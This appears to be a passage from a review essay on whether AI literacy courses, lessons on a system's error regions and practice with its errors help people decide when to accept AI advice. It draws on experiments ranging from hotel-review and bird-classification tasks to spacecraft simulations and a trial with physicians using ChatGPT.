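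A lesson can also change what people believe an AI system is. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 470 people to watch either no video or a short one that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models, such as having intentions or remembering things. A follow-up with 604 people confirmed this, but the researchers described the effects on reliance as "nuanced". So a lesson that corrects a belief about what a chatbot is may not produce a matching change in how people use its answers.

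### Length, practice or the outcome measured?

Lesson length cannot fully explain these differences. Morrill and Noetel's text reduced under-reliance, while Puppart and Aru's, which took about as long to read, increased it. The French workshop lasted nearly 30 times as long as the Estonian students' reading, but it also included practice. To separate the effect of length from that of practice, researchers would need to give another group two hours of explanation without exercises.

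Practice is a more promising explanation. The French pupils practised judging prompts, rewriting them and asking further questions, and could do all three in the test. The Estonian students read about asking ChatGPT again and rewording the question, but then had to accept or reject a fixed screenshot. They could not have used most of these habits even if they had learned them perfectly from the text.

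The researchers also measured different things, and that difference may matter more than the practice itself. A general lesson can make someone doubt a piece of advice without helping her judge whether the doubt is justified. How much harm the doubt does depends on what she can do next.

Whether a general course on AI helps can depend on whether people are able to check the answers they doubt. Suppose the radiologist from the earlier example accepts the system's answer in every disagreement, and the system is right in 71 of every 100. A general course then makes her doubt one answer in five, regardless of whether it is right. If she rejects every answer she doubts, she rejects about 14 right ones and 6 wrong ones, for a net loss of 8 correct decisions. If she instead checks each doubtful answer with a colleague who judges correctly 80% of the time, she loses about 3 right answers and catches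 about 5 wrong ones, for a net gain of 2.

The Estonian experiment resembles the first situation, and the French one is closer to the second. This could help explain why more scepticism accompanied worse decisions in the Estonian experiment but slightly better answers in the French one. However, the workshop pupils also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, which may explain part of their gain. The two studies also differed in the students' ages, the tasks and the chatbots. Researchers could test the effect of checking by giving everyone the same lesson and letting only half of them check the advice before deciding.

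Questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing what people do. In the French study, pupils' answers about their attitudes to AI had almost no correlation with their final scores (0.01). The workshop changed the pupils' behaviour but barely changed those answers. The Estonian students said the text had taught them to use ChatGPT wisely, but they then rejected more of its right answers than the control group did. An employer who relied on questionnaires could therefore have dismissed the French workshop and approved the Estonian text.

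Measuring how much people use AI would not be enough either. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) found that students' AI literacy predicted how they relied on language models but not how much. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a useful course might not change how much students use them.

The timing of the tests also limits what employers can conclude from these studies. Puppart and Aru tested students immediately after they read the text, and Clerc and colleagues waited two days. Staff who take an AI literacy course would have to apply it for months, often to systems their employer has since updated or replaced.

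## Does teaching where a particular system fails help?

Unlike a general warning, a lesson on where a particular system fails can show people which of its answers to doubt. Whoever builds the lesson has to find the kinds of cases the system often gets wrong, choose which are worth teaching, and explain them so that learners can recognise new examples. Since 2021, researchers have automated much of this work, with mixed results.

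### Choosing which cases to teach

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) starts with a model of the learner. Before training, she follows a habit, such as relying on the system whenever she thinks she is likely to be wrong. Each case she studies in training teaches her either to rely on the system or to answer for herself. When a new case is similar enough to one she has studied, she does what that case taught her. If several studied cases are similar enough but teach different choices, the more similar ones count for more. If none is similar enough, she falls back on her habit.

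People who learn about one of a system's failures may apply the lesson too narrowly or too broadly. A radiologist who sees the system mistake a scar for a tumour might apply the lesson only to nearly identical scars and learn almost nothing, or apply it to every bright line on a scan and reject good advice.

The method also needs past cases for which the right answer is known, along with an estimate of whether the person or the system is more likely to get each one right. It then looks for the set of lessons, D, that leaves the fewest errors:

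L(D) = number of past cases the learner would get wrong after the lessons in D

Comparing every possible set would take too long, so the algorithm adds one lesson at a time:

1. For each past case and each possible radius, calculate what L would be if the learner studied that case too.
2. Discard any lesson whose radius takes in too many cases that call for the opposite choice.
3. Add the lesson that gives the lowest L, then start again.

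Suppose the radiologist would get 20 past scans wrong without training. A lesson on scars would cut that to 13, one on old rib fractures to 14, and one on blurred scans to 16, so the algorithm picks the lesson on scars first. If most of the scans with fractures also show scars, adding the fracture lesson would only cut the errors from 13 to 12. Adding the lesson on blurred scans would cut them to 9, so the algorithm picks that one next.

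Mozannar and colleagues prove that this procedure removes at least 63% of the errors that the best possible set of the same size would remove. The proof holds only if learners behave as the model assumes and every case within a lesson's radius calls for the same choice.

The method also works much better with information about where the learner tends to go wrong. In one simulation, people were more accurate than the AI but relied on it too much. Without lessons, they scored 16.7 percentage points below someone who always chose the better of the two, and 30 lessons cut the gap to 6.4 points. When the algorithm lacked that information, the gap was still 13.5 points. A hospital that wanted lessons suited to its radiologists would therefore need a record of how they read scans without the system.

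### Who learned the error regions?

Mozannar and colleagues then tried the method on online workers who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. They had first examined one of the best real models for this task but found only a few small error regions, so they simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics, such as music or soccer, and always wrong on the others.

Participants studied nine cases. For each one, they answered the question themselves or left it to the AI, then saw the correct answer and the AI's. Next they saw a list of words typical of the region and two related cases that called for opposite choices, to show where the region ended. Finally, they wrote a rule in their own words, such as "the AI is good at soccer". They could reread their rules during a 15-question test.

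In the test, trained participants could press a button to let the AI answer but could not see its answer first. The experiment therefore measured how well they delegated, not how they handled disagreement or whether they accepted advice. An untrained comparison group saw the AI's answers, which gave it an advantage. Scores measure how closely an answer's wording matches that of the correct answer.

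| | Trained, AI's answer hidden | Untrained, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 58.2% | 57.6% |
| Score on questions they answered themselves | 67.6% | 57.6% |
| Score on questions they left to the AI | 50.7% | 57.8% |
| Share of questions left to the AI | 55.2% | 48.9% |

Trained participants did well on the questions they kept, but they were poor at choosing which ones to delegate to the AI. The AI alone scored 46.7% on the test, so it would have scored about that on questions delegated at random. On the questions the trained group delegated, it scored only four points higher. These figures imply that the AI would have been right on about 42% of the questions they kept. Participants seem to have learned to keep questions they could answer, more than to recognise topics on which the AI failed.

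The researchers also read the participants' rules without knowing their scores, and judged that 25 of the 50 trained participants had drawn the right lessons. Those 25 scored 62.8% overall, and the rest scored 53.5%. Attentiveness may explain part of that gap, since careful readers probably write better rules and also answer more questions correctly. Even participants who could describe where the AI fails didn't always act on it. They scored only 53.4% on the questions they left to the AI, although following their rules would have led them to delegate mostly questions it got right.

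A third group studied examples with the most influential words highlighted, but without the related cases that marked the edge of each region. Only 14 of these 50 participants drew the right lessons, and the group scored 52.9% overall. They couldn't see the AI's answers either, so this comparison is fairer than the one with the untrained group. It suggests that people find an error region more easily when they can see where it ends.

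### Putting the regions into words

Half the participants had failed to describe the regions correctly, so the next version of the method supplied the descriptions. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) first had 25 people do a task without an AI and then with one, to estimate how accurate people were alone and when they chose to use the AI.

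An algorithm then searched for groups of similar cases in which people's usual choice led to errors:

gain from a region = errors under people's usual choices − errors if they followed the region's rule

It kept a region if the gain was large enough, the region was neither tiny nor huge, and the same rule (use the AI or ignore it) suited most cases in the region. A radiologist might therefore learn that she wrongly rejects the system's markings on blurred scans, which a list of the system's failures would not show.

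To describe a region, a large language model received captions for 15 cases inside it and five outside, and wrote a summary of what set the 15 apart. A program then looked for the case outside the region that fitted the summary best and the case inside the region that fitted it worst. The language model used both to improve the summary. In one example, it first described a group of images as highways at night in various kinds of weather. After comparing them with a crowded city street at night, it added that the highways were clear of traffic.

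All participants read a card that described the AI and gave its accuracy overall and on some kinds of case. Trained participants also worked through lessons. In each, they judged a case with the AI's advice, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and read the region's description and rule. They could also see how accurate people and the AI were in that region and browse more examples from it. At the end, they repeated any lesson whose case they had got wrong.

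The researchers tested the method on two tasks with real AI systems. In the first, about 50 people per group decided whether a blurred road photograph showed a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition model. The second used MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, with answers and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model.

| | Traffic lights | MMLU questions |
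|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no onboarding | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |

On the traffic lights, onboarding raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042 after a correction for multiple tests). Trained participants also decided faster and clicked "Use AI answer" on 25.5% of images, compared with 16.5% for untrained participants. Using the AI more cannot explain the gain by itself, because people and the AI were about equally accurate. Choosing between their answers without knowing which was better would have given about 79% accuracy.

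The trained participants may have become better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, or just better at reading blurred photographs, since the lessons gave them practice with feedback. Mozannar and colleagues tried to rule out the second explanation with a simpler form of onboarding, which used examples from regions found by an older method and left out the descriptions. That group scored 80.4%, which was not significantly better than the group with no onboarding. But it also scored only 2.2 points below the fully trained group, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Practice therefore remains a plausible explanation for much of the gain. We also can't decide between the explanations by looking at how participants handled disagreements, because they saw the AI's advice from the start and never gave their own answers first.

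### Why onboarding failed on the exam questions

On MMLU, onboarding had no detectable effect. The 2023 paper suggests that GPT-3.5's explanations already helped people, because they often showed that the model was unsure. Onboarding also had little left to correct, since untrained participants using the AI already scored slightly higher than the AI alone. People alone were right on 53% of questions and the AI on 73%, so the average participant should have overruled the AI only on groups of questions where it did unusually badly.

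Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) examined this failure in more detail in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They asked whether language models have error regions worth teaching, whether software can describe those regions, and whether people can use the descriptions.

They judged a possible error region by two figures:

coverage = the system's errors in the region / all of its errors

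error ratio = its wrong answers in the region / its right answers in the region

A region with low coverage accounts for too few errors to be worth learning, and one with a low error ratio gives people little reason to doubt the system. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, meaning the system gets at least one in three answers in the region wrong. They then grouped questions by existing labels, such as the exam subject or the school maths skill each one tests.

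| Questions | Model | Regions found | Share of all errors covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, mathematics | GPT-3.5-turbo | Every subject | 100% |
| MMLU, health | GPT-3.5-turbo | 2 | 36.7% |
| School maths | GPT-3.5-turbo | 5 | 37.6% |
| School maths | GPT-4o | 1 | 11.2% |

GPT-3.5 had error regions, but the newer GPT-4o had only one on the school maths problems, and a user who learned it perfectly would still have no warning of 89% of the model's errors. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and later models are more accurate. Researchers could look for weaker patterns in such models by lowering the minimum error ratio, but people have little reason to overrule a system in a region where it is wrong one time in ten.

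Even at the chosen minimum, the system is right two times in three. In such a region, the radiologist, who is right on 70% of scans, would do slightly better by trusting herself, but someone who is right half the time would do worse by trusting their own judgment. A rule to avoid the system there would therefore help some people and hurt others, depending on their own accuracy, which is why the 2023 method compares the AI's accuracy with people's.

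Stringham and colleagues next tested how well software could describe the regions they had found, scoring the match from 1 to 5. The 2023 method scored between 2.4 and 3.25. Descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important. The researchers got better results on most of the question sets by giving GPT-4o all of a model's wrong answers and asking what they had in common. That approach scored between 2.2 and 4.5.

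They suggest that poor descriptions may explain the failure on MMLU. Their experiment with users makes this less likely. It used the same descriptions as the 2023 study, and 18 of 20 participants became better at predicting when the AI would fail. If the descriptions were good enough for that, people in the earlier study may have struggled with the next step, finding the right answer themselves when they expected an error. The new experiment left out that step. Participants only said whether they would use the AI for each question, so it did not measure disagreement, or even whether people accepted advice.

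The improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations), but there was no control group, and participants judged the same 20 questions before and after the lesson. Some may have done better because they had more time to think about the questions. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had first tried online workers, but thought only two of the six in a pilot had understood the task.

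The results also varied greatly by subject. The table shows how often participants correctly predicted whether the AI would fail.

| Subject | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions named most of the subjects that improved. In the subjects that got worse, participants seem to have applied descriptions to questions that did not really fit them. A rule about "elementary mathematics" is easy to apply to an arithmetic question, but it is harder to tell whether the rule covers a statistics question. The radiologist would have similar trouble if her instructor warned her about "unusual tissue" instead of surgical scars.

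### Knowing that the system is probably wrong

Software can recognise the error region for the user. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, displayed a warning with each case from an error region, stating how accurate the AI was on that type of case. The warnings help people at the moment of decision rather than train them, but they show how much people could gain if they recognised error regions perfectly.

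The 225 online participants each judged 30 hotel reviews, satellite images or bird photographs. Some worked alone, some with a simulated AI, and some with the AI and the warnings. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on two of five in one error region and one of five in another. Participants who had the AI saw its answer together with the case, so the experiment did not record their judgments before they saw it.

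Warnings did not significantly improve people's overall accuracy with the AI in any of the three tasks. With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In the review and bird tasks, people with the AI and warnings did significantly better than people working alone, while people with the AI but no warnings did not. In the satellite task, people working alone were already right about 90% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

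The warnings clearly helped with one pair of woodpecker species that the AI usually confused. People could tell the two species apart without the AI, but did worse when they saw its wrong answers. With the warning, they did about as well as people working alone, because they already knew enough to correct the AI and only needed a reason to use that knowledge.

On the hotel reviews, people alone were right just 56% of the time, and the warnings did not help them in either error region. Each review was either genuine or fake, and the AI was right on only one in five in those regions, so people could have been right on four in five by always choosing the opposite of its answer, without judging the reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. A lesson on error regions may therefore have to include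 what to do in them. When there are more than two possible answers, people can't just reverse the system's answer and need some other way to find the right one.

### Teaching people the system's own patterns

If people cannot correct a system because they are bad at the task, training could make them better at it. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tried this with fake hotel reviews by teaching people the patterns a computer model had found. One pattern, which gives the paper its title, is that people who invent a hotel stay tend to name the city, while real guests are more likely to mention particular places.

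In the first experiment, 480 online participants judged 20 reviews each without any help from the model, most of them after taking one of five tutorials. Some read general guidelines, such as that fake reviews use more superlatives. Others judged ten example reviews and then saw the answer, the model's prediction and the words that had influenced it, and one group did both.

Accuracy reached about 60% after the tutorials. Every trained group was more accurate than untrained people, but the difference was significant only for the group given guidelines and the group given randomly chosen examples. Examples that an algorithm had selected to cover the model's main patterns, or to repeat them at intervals, did no better than random ones. About 90% of participants who had both guidelines and examples found them useful, although their accuracy was not significantly higher than that of untrained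 people.

Learners struggled partly because the patterns made little sense to them. In earlier interviews, all 12 participants who had studied examples were confused about why particular words counted as signs of a fake. In a second experiment, everyone took a tutorial, and some also had help during the test. Highlighting suspicious words in red and reassuring ones in green raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%, still well below the model's 86%. Also showing the model's prediction did not significantly improve accuracy further.

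The model happened to be right on all ten tutorial examples, so participants learned how it succeeded but not where it failed. Such training can improve a person's initial judgment, which is useful if she is bad at the task. But the more closely she learns to imitate the system, the more of its mistakes she is likely to share without noticing. Lai and colleagues did not measure whether participants came to share the model's mistakes. Participants in the first experiment had no advice to disagree with, and those in the second saw any prediction together with the review.

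### When there is no agreed right answer

All these experiments used tasks with a known answer because the researchers needed one to identify the AI's errors. Since 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to prioritise. According to *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), staff focus on short-term risks to a child's safety, while the tool predicts indirect signs of risk over a much longer period.

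A neighbour might report that a toddler has been left alone tonight, in a family with no earlier record. If the tool gives a low score and the screener wants someone to visit at once, both may be right, because the score concerns the coming years and the screener is worried about tonight. If the tool's long-term prediction came true, researchers who counted every such case as a success for the tool would classify her decision as under-reliance.

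After their 2022 paper, Kawakami and colleagues therefore asked staff to help design the training materials, including what people should learn and how to measure it. *Training Towards Critical Use* (2023) describes the aim as learning to set AI predictions against human knowledge. The screener would need to know what the tool predicts and which facts from the call it cannot access. But r and s, the shares of right corrections accepted and wrong ones rejected, cannot show whether she has learned this, because both require an agreed right answer. An assessor would have to examine her reasons for departing from the score.

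### When the system changes

Lessons about where a system fails can go out of date when developers update it. Cabrera and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which developers said that fixing one problem could make a model fail in unrelated ways. Users then keep expecting the old errors and may not expect the new ones.

In the earlier example, the radiologist had learned to keep her answer whenever she saw a surgical scar, which raised her accuracy from 85% to 86.2%. Suppose an update fixes the problem with scars but causes as many errors elsewhere, so that the system is still right on 85% of scans. A scar now appears in 20% of disagreements, whether the system is right or wrong. If she keeps following her rule, she rejects the system's answer in a fifth of the disagreements where it is right, and in only a fifth of those where it is wrong. Her accuracy falls to 82%, three points lower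 than it would be without the rule, and this loss is more than twice the rule's earlier gain.

Cabrera and colleagues propose issuing new descriptions with each new version of a model. Automated methods make that easier, since a developer can run the updated system on past cases and search for error regions again. But staff would also have to unlearn rules that no longer hold, and none of these experiments tested whether they can.

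## Does practice with a system's errors help?

Practising with a system's errors is meant to build a habit of checking its answers. A person who has seen only correct advice has little reason to keep checking it, and seeing some errors in training may give her one. The habit does not depend on knowing where the system fails, so it can still help after a software update makes a rule about surgical scars useless.

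*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes two feedback loops. Each correct answer raises a person's trust, so she checks less. Skipping a check seldom causes a problem, because the system is usually right, so she checks even less the next time. An error has the opposite effect, which the researchers expected to be much stronger than the effect of a correct answer. If the radiologist's system is wrong on one scan in twenty, she has a 36% chance of meeting no errors in her first 20 scans, so her checking may lapse before she has seen the system fail.

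People look less carefully when they have an automated aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from around 2000, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond to events on its gauges and map. Half had an aid that announced these events but left out six of them. They missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without an aid missed 0.18. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall (89 compared with 84).

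### Warning people about the errors

The simplest training is to tell people about this tendency. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, found that people trained this way followed fewer wrong instructions from an aid but were no better at noticing events the aid missed. The NASA report gives figures for what appears to be the same experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. All the students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

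| What students learned beforehand | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
| They must check, and people tend to rely on such aids too much | 2.59 |

Only the explanation of people's errors made a significant difference, and even the students who received it followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Working in pairs and showing the word "Verify" with every instruction did not help. The students did not give their own view before seeing the advice, so the experiment measured whether they accepted advice, not how they handled disagreement with it. Skitka analysed only the errors that the aid had caused, so the trained students may also have ignored more of its correct instructions.

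Doubting the aid was not enough to stop people from following its wrong instructions. In the experiment with 80 students, those who had the aid thought about 82% of its instructions were right, when 94% were. They still followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong ones.

### Letting people meet the errors

A research group in Berlin exposed people to the errors themselves. Its participants, mostly engineering students, supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an alarm came on and an aid diagnosed the fault. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, which contained enough information to show whether it was wrong.

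*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) studied practice with faults that a diagnostic aid failed to report. The researchers warned all 24 participants that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the participants, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults in training, and the researchers told them afterwards which faults they had overlooked. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes.

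| | Only warned | Also met unreported faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute when no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |

Practice prepared people for the system's first failure. Those who had only read or heard a warning caught up after experiencing one failure on the job, but in a hospital that failure could be a missed tumour.

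The benefit did not extend to another type of error. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of participants followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Both groups had checked only about 60% of the relevant readings for its earlier diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment in which participants trained with wrong diagnoses instead. They later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, but they did not watch the system more closely when no alarm was on. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend including every type of failure in training. If radiologists behave the same way, practice with missed tumours would make them search unmarked scans more carefully but accept false markings as readily as before.

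### Does the effect outlast a run of correct advice?

Reichenbach and colleagues tested this with 88 engineering students on the same simulation. Half received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before it failed at the end.

The early error sharply reduced trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Checking did not decline as trust returned. During the longer run, people who had experienced the early error looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. The gap lasted for the full two hours.

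The evidence on following wrong advice is weaker. The table shows how many of the 22 people in each group accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No early error | 6 | 3 |
| Early error | 0 | 2 |

Reichenbach and colleagues combine the columns and report that 4.5% of people with the early experience followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of those without it. The difference is statistically significant, but it comes almost entirely from the shorter run. After the longer run of 20 correct diagnoses, the number who followed the wrong diagnosis differed by one person between the two groups. The numbers are too small to show whether the protection lasted. Participants did not record their own diagnosis before seeing the aid's, so this experiment also measured acceptance of advice.

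### Checking without noticing

More checking does not always prevent people from following wrong advice. In another experiment on the spacecraft simulation, 18 participants followed a wrong diagnosis (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*). Eleven of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They had spent no longer on each reading than usual, whereas participants who caught the error had slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid.

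Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation after the final diagnosis and asked people what they had seen. Of the 11 who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the necessary readings, but four of them could not report the readings correctly. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

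Similarly, a radiologist might open a patient's older scan out of habit and not notice that the spot was already there. An instructor who counted how often the radiologist opened older scans would conclude that the training had worked. To find out whether it had, the instructor would need to include some scans that the system got wrong and see whether the radiologist noticed the errors.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", and that simple practice does not overcome insufficient checking. The experiments above are compatible with this if "prevented" means eliminated. Explaining the bias led Skitka's students to follow about a third fewer wrong instructions, and an early error made the Berlin students check more, but some people in both experiments still followed wrong advice.

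### Debugging an AI system

In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) based a training exercise on debugging, in which programmers find and correct errors in software. The exercise was for users of an AI system that judges whether hotel reviews are genuine or fake. The 234 online participants judged ten reviews, worked through eight more, and then judged another ten. For each of the 20 test reviews, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice with the ten words that had influenced it most, and could then change their answer. This let the researchers observe disagreement directly.

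Three of the four groups did a debugging exercise on the middle eight reviews. Participants decided whether the AI's advice was right and corrected the colour of any word it had highlighted wrongly. For example, if the AI had marked the word "hotel" as a sign of a fake, they could change it to neutral. They then learned whether the advice was right and which corrections they had missed. The fourth group judged the same eight reviews without debugging or feedback.

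He and colleagues expected participants to discover that both the advice and the highlighted words could be unreliable. Participants might also learn when to trust the AI by comparing the highlights with written guidelines on spotting fake reviews. That should have improved their estimate of the AI's accuracy and their decisions in particular cases.

After the exercise, people did not accept a larger share of right corrections (r) or reject a larger share of wrong ones (s). The table shows both shares before and after the exercise.

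| | All three debugging groups | Group that met the AI's weaknesses first |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 67% to 63% | 68% to 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer in disagreements | 34% to 28% | 39% to 29% |
| r | 38% to 30% | 43% to 29% |
| s | 64% to 61% | 59% to 61% |

Before the exercise, participants switched to the AI's answer about equally often when it was right (38%) and when it was wrong (36%). Afterwards, they switched less often when it was right (30%) and slightly more often when it was wrong (39%). They had become less likely to follow good advice and no better at rejecting bad advice. The figures for wrong advice are rough because the AI was wrong on only two reviews in each set of ten.

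The fall in accuracy was statistically significant, but the exercise may not have caused it. When He and colleagues compared the changes in all four groups, including the one that did no debugging, they found no significant differences. The session lasted 51 minutes on average, so some participants may have become tired.

### Why the exercise did not improve people's estimates

The AI was right on eight of the ten reviews in each test set. Participants who did the exercise thought the AI was right on about six, both before and after the exercise. He et al. suggest that the exercise left a bad impression of the AI and made its highlighted words seem less plausible. They also think people overrated their own ability, and that the task may have been too hard for online workers to learn much about the AI.

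A simpler explanation is that the practice reviews made the AI look less accurate than it normally was. It was wrong on half of them, compared with a fifth of the test reviews, and nobody told participants its usual accuracy. Someone who assumed the practice reviews were typical would have had no reason to raise an estimate that the AI was right six times in ten.

A radiologist who drew the same conclusion about her own system would trust it too little and keep initial judgments she should change. Instructors who add errors to practice sessions should therefore also tell trainees how often the system fails in normal use.

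The order of the examples may also matter. One group saw the AI's strengths first, starting with correct advice and helpful highlights and ending with wrong advice and unhelpful highlights. A second group saw the examples in the opposite order, and a third saw them in random order. Reliance on the AI fell most clearly in the group that saw its weaknesses first. In the strengths-first group, 14 of 60 people later scored above 80% without simply following all the advice, compared with nine of 58 in the weaknesses-first group.

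He and colleagues therefore advise against letting a system make a bad first impression. But 11 of the 57 people who did no debugging also scored above 80%, and none of the differences between orders was statistically significant. Starting with a system's strengths is an easy precaution, but the experiment does not show that it improves decisions.

### What people learn without feedback

A person can see many errors and learn nothing if she never finds out that they were errors. In April 2023, researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology tested what people learn while working with an AI's advice (Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*). They had 100 online participants sort photographs of black birds into four species. Participants took a test of eight photographs, judged 16 with the AI's advice, then took another test of eight. During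 the 16, they answered each one before seeing the advice, so the researchers could see when they disagreed with it.

The AI was wrong on 8 of the 16 photographs, although it was normally right on 88%. Participants received no feedback. Half of them saw only the AI's answer, and the others also saw correctly labeled photographs of the species it had named and of a similar species.

People who saw only the AI's answer did not improve between the two tests (an average change of −0.19 photographs). Those who also saw the labelled photographs improved by an average of 0.63 photographs, which was significantly more. They rejected wrong advice more often when their first view was right (an s of 75%, compared with 65%) and accepted right advice more often when their first view was wrong (an r of 66%, compared with 58%), but neither difference was significant.

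Across both groups, participants who learned more about the birds were better at keeping their right answers when the AI was wrong. Learning was not linked overall to accepting the AI's corrections when it was right. Schemmer and colleagues did not randomly assign how much each person learned, so attentive people may have done well on both measures. The researchers measured knowledge of the birds, not of the AI's errors. Their result suggests that practice can help by making people better at the task itself, which would also protect them from errors nobody had anticipated.

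### Signs of an error or lower trust?

After meeting errors, the Berlin participants checked more closely only for the type of failure they had met. If the errors had only lowered their trust, they should have become more suspicious of everything the aid did. They learned to check all the diagnoses and could then tell from the readings which ones to reject, but they did not learn to recognise which were likely to be wrong before checking.

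This habit can help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice only when they have a reliable way to check it. In the spacecraft study, participants had readings that could prove the aid wrong and had practised diagnosing faults without it. The people judging hotel reviews had only general guidelines and highlighted words that could mislead them. After the debugging exercise, they had more reason to doubt the AI but no reliable way to check its answers, so they more often kept their own.

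A habit of checking could help the radiologist catch a false marking when she has an older scan to compare. But when she has only today's image, extra suspicion could lead her to reject a correct marking.

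## What have studies of clinicians found?

Clinicians should be better than online workers at catching an AI system's errors, because they know medicine and can check a suggested diagnosis against the patient's symptoms and test results. But a radiologist with 20 years' experience who has never studied AI may know less about how AI systems fail than a new graduate who has taken a long course on it. Most studies of clinicians compare people with more and less clinical training, and very few can show what AI training adds.

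### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

The most relevant trial took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The course covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically. It was ten times as long as the French school workshop that Clerc and colleagues tested.

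Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases from short written descriptions. They could use their normal reference sources and, if they wished, a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly chose 22 physicians to receive the recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, the errors were meant to be "subtle yet clinically significant", but noticeable to a trained doctor.

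Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. They gave credit for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps, but gave the most credit for the diagnosis the participant thought most likely.

| | Advice without inserted errors | Errors in three of six vignettes | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall diagnostic score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
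| Score for the most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

Both differences were highly statistically significant. They probably understate the effect of each error, because only three of the six vignettes contained one. If the errors didn't lower scores on the other three, a 14-point average fall means a fall of about 28 points on the flawed vignettes. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, their scores fell by about 40 points on each flawed vignette.

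A model in ordinary use would probably be wrong less often. If one case in twenty contained an error that lowered performance by 28 points, the average drop would be only 1.4 points. But the research on practice with errors suggests that physicians who rarely see errors may be less likely to catch them.

The size of the fall also depends on the scoring. In the entry that MedPath reproduces, the best answer for the most likely diagnosis earns 18 points, and most other correct items earn one. An earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave that answer two points. The heavier weighting makes the overall score fall further when wrong advice leads a physician to the wrong diagnosis. This is reasonable because the main diagnosis matters most to the patient, but it makes the 14-point fall hard to compare with results from other trials.

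Qazi and colleagues compared the final scores of two groups. They did not compare each physician's diagnosis before and after reading the advice, so they did not observe disagreement. It is also unclear whether physicians who accepted a wrong diagnosis had checked it and missed the error, as some people did in the spacecraft experiments.

### How much did the course help?

The trial shows that wrong advice can mislead physicians even after 20 hours of AI training. It cannot show whether the course made them harder to mislead, because every participant had taken it. The errors lowered the trained physicians' scores by 14 points. If untrained physicians would have lost 20 points, the course prevented almost a third of the loss. If they would have lost 14, it had no effect, and if they would have lost only ten, it made physicians easier to mislead.

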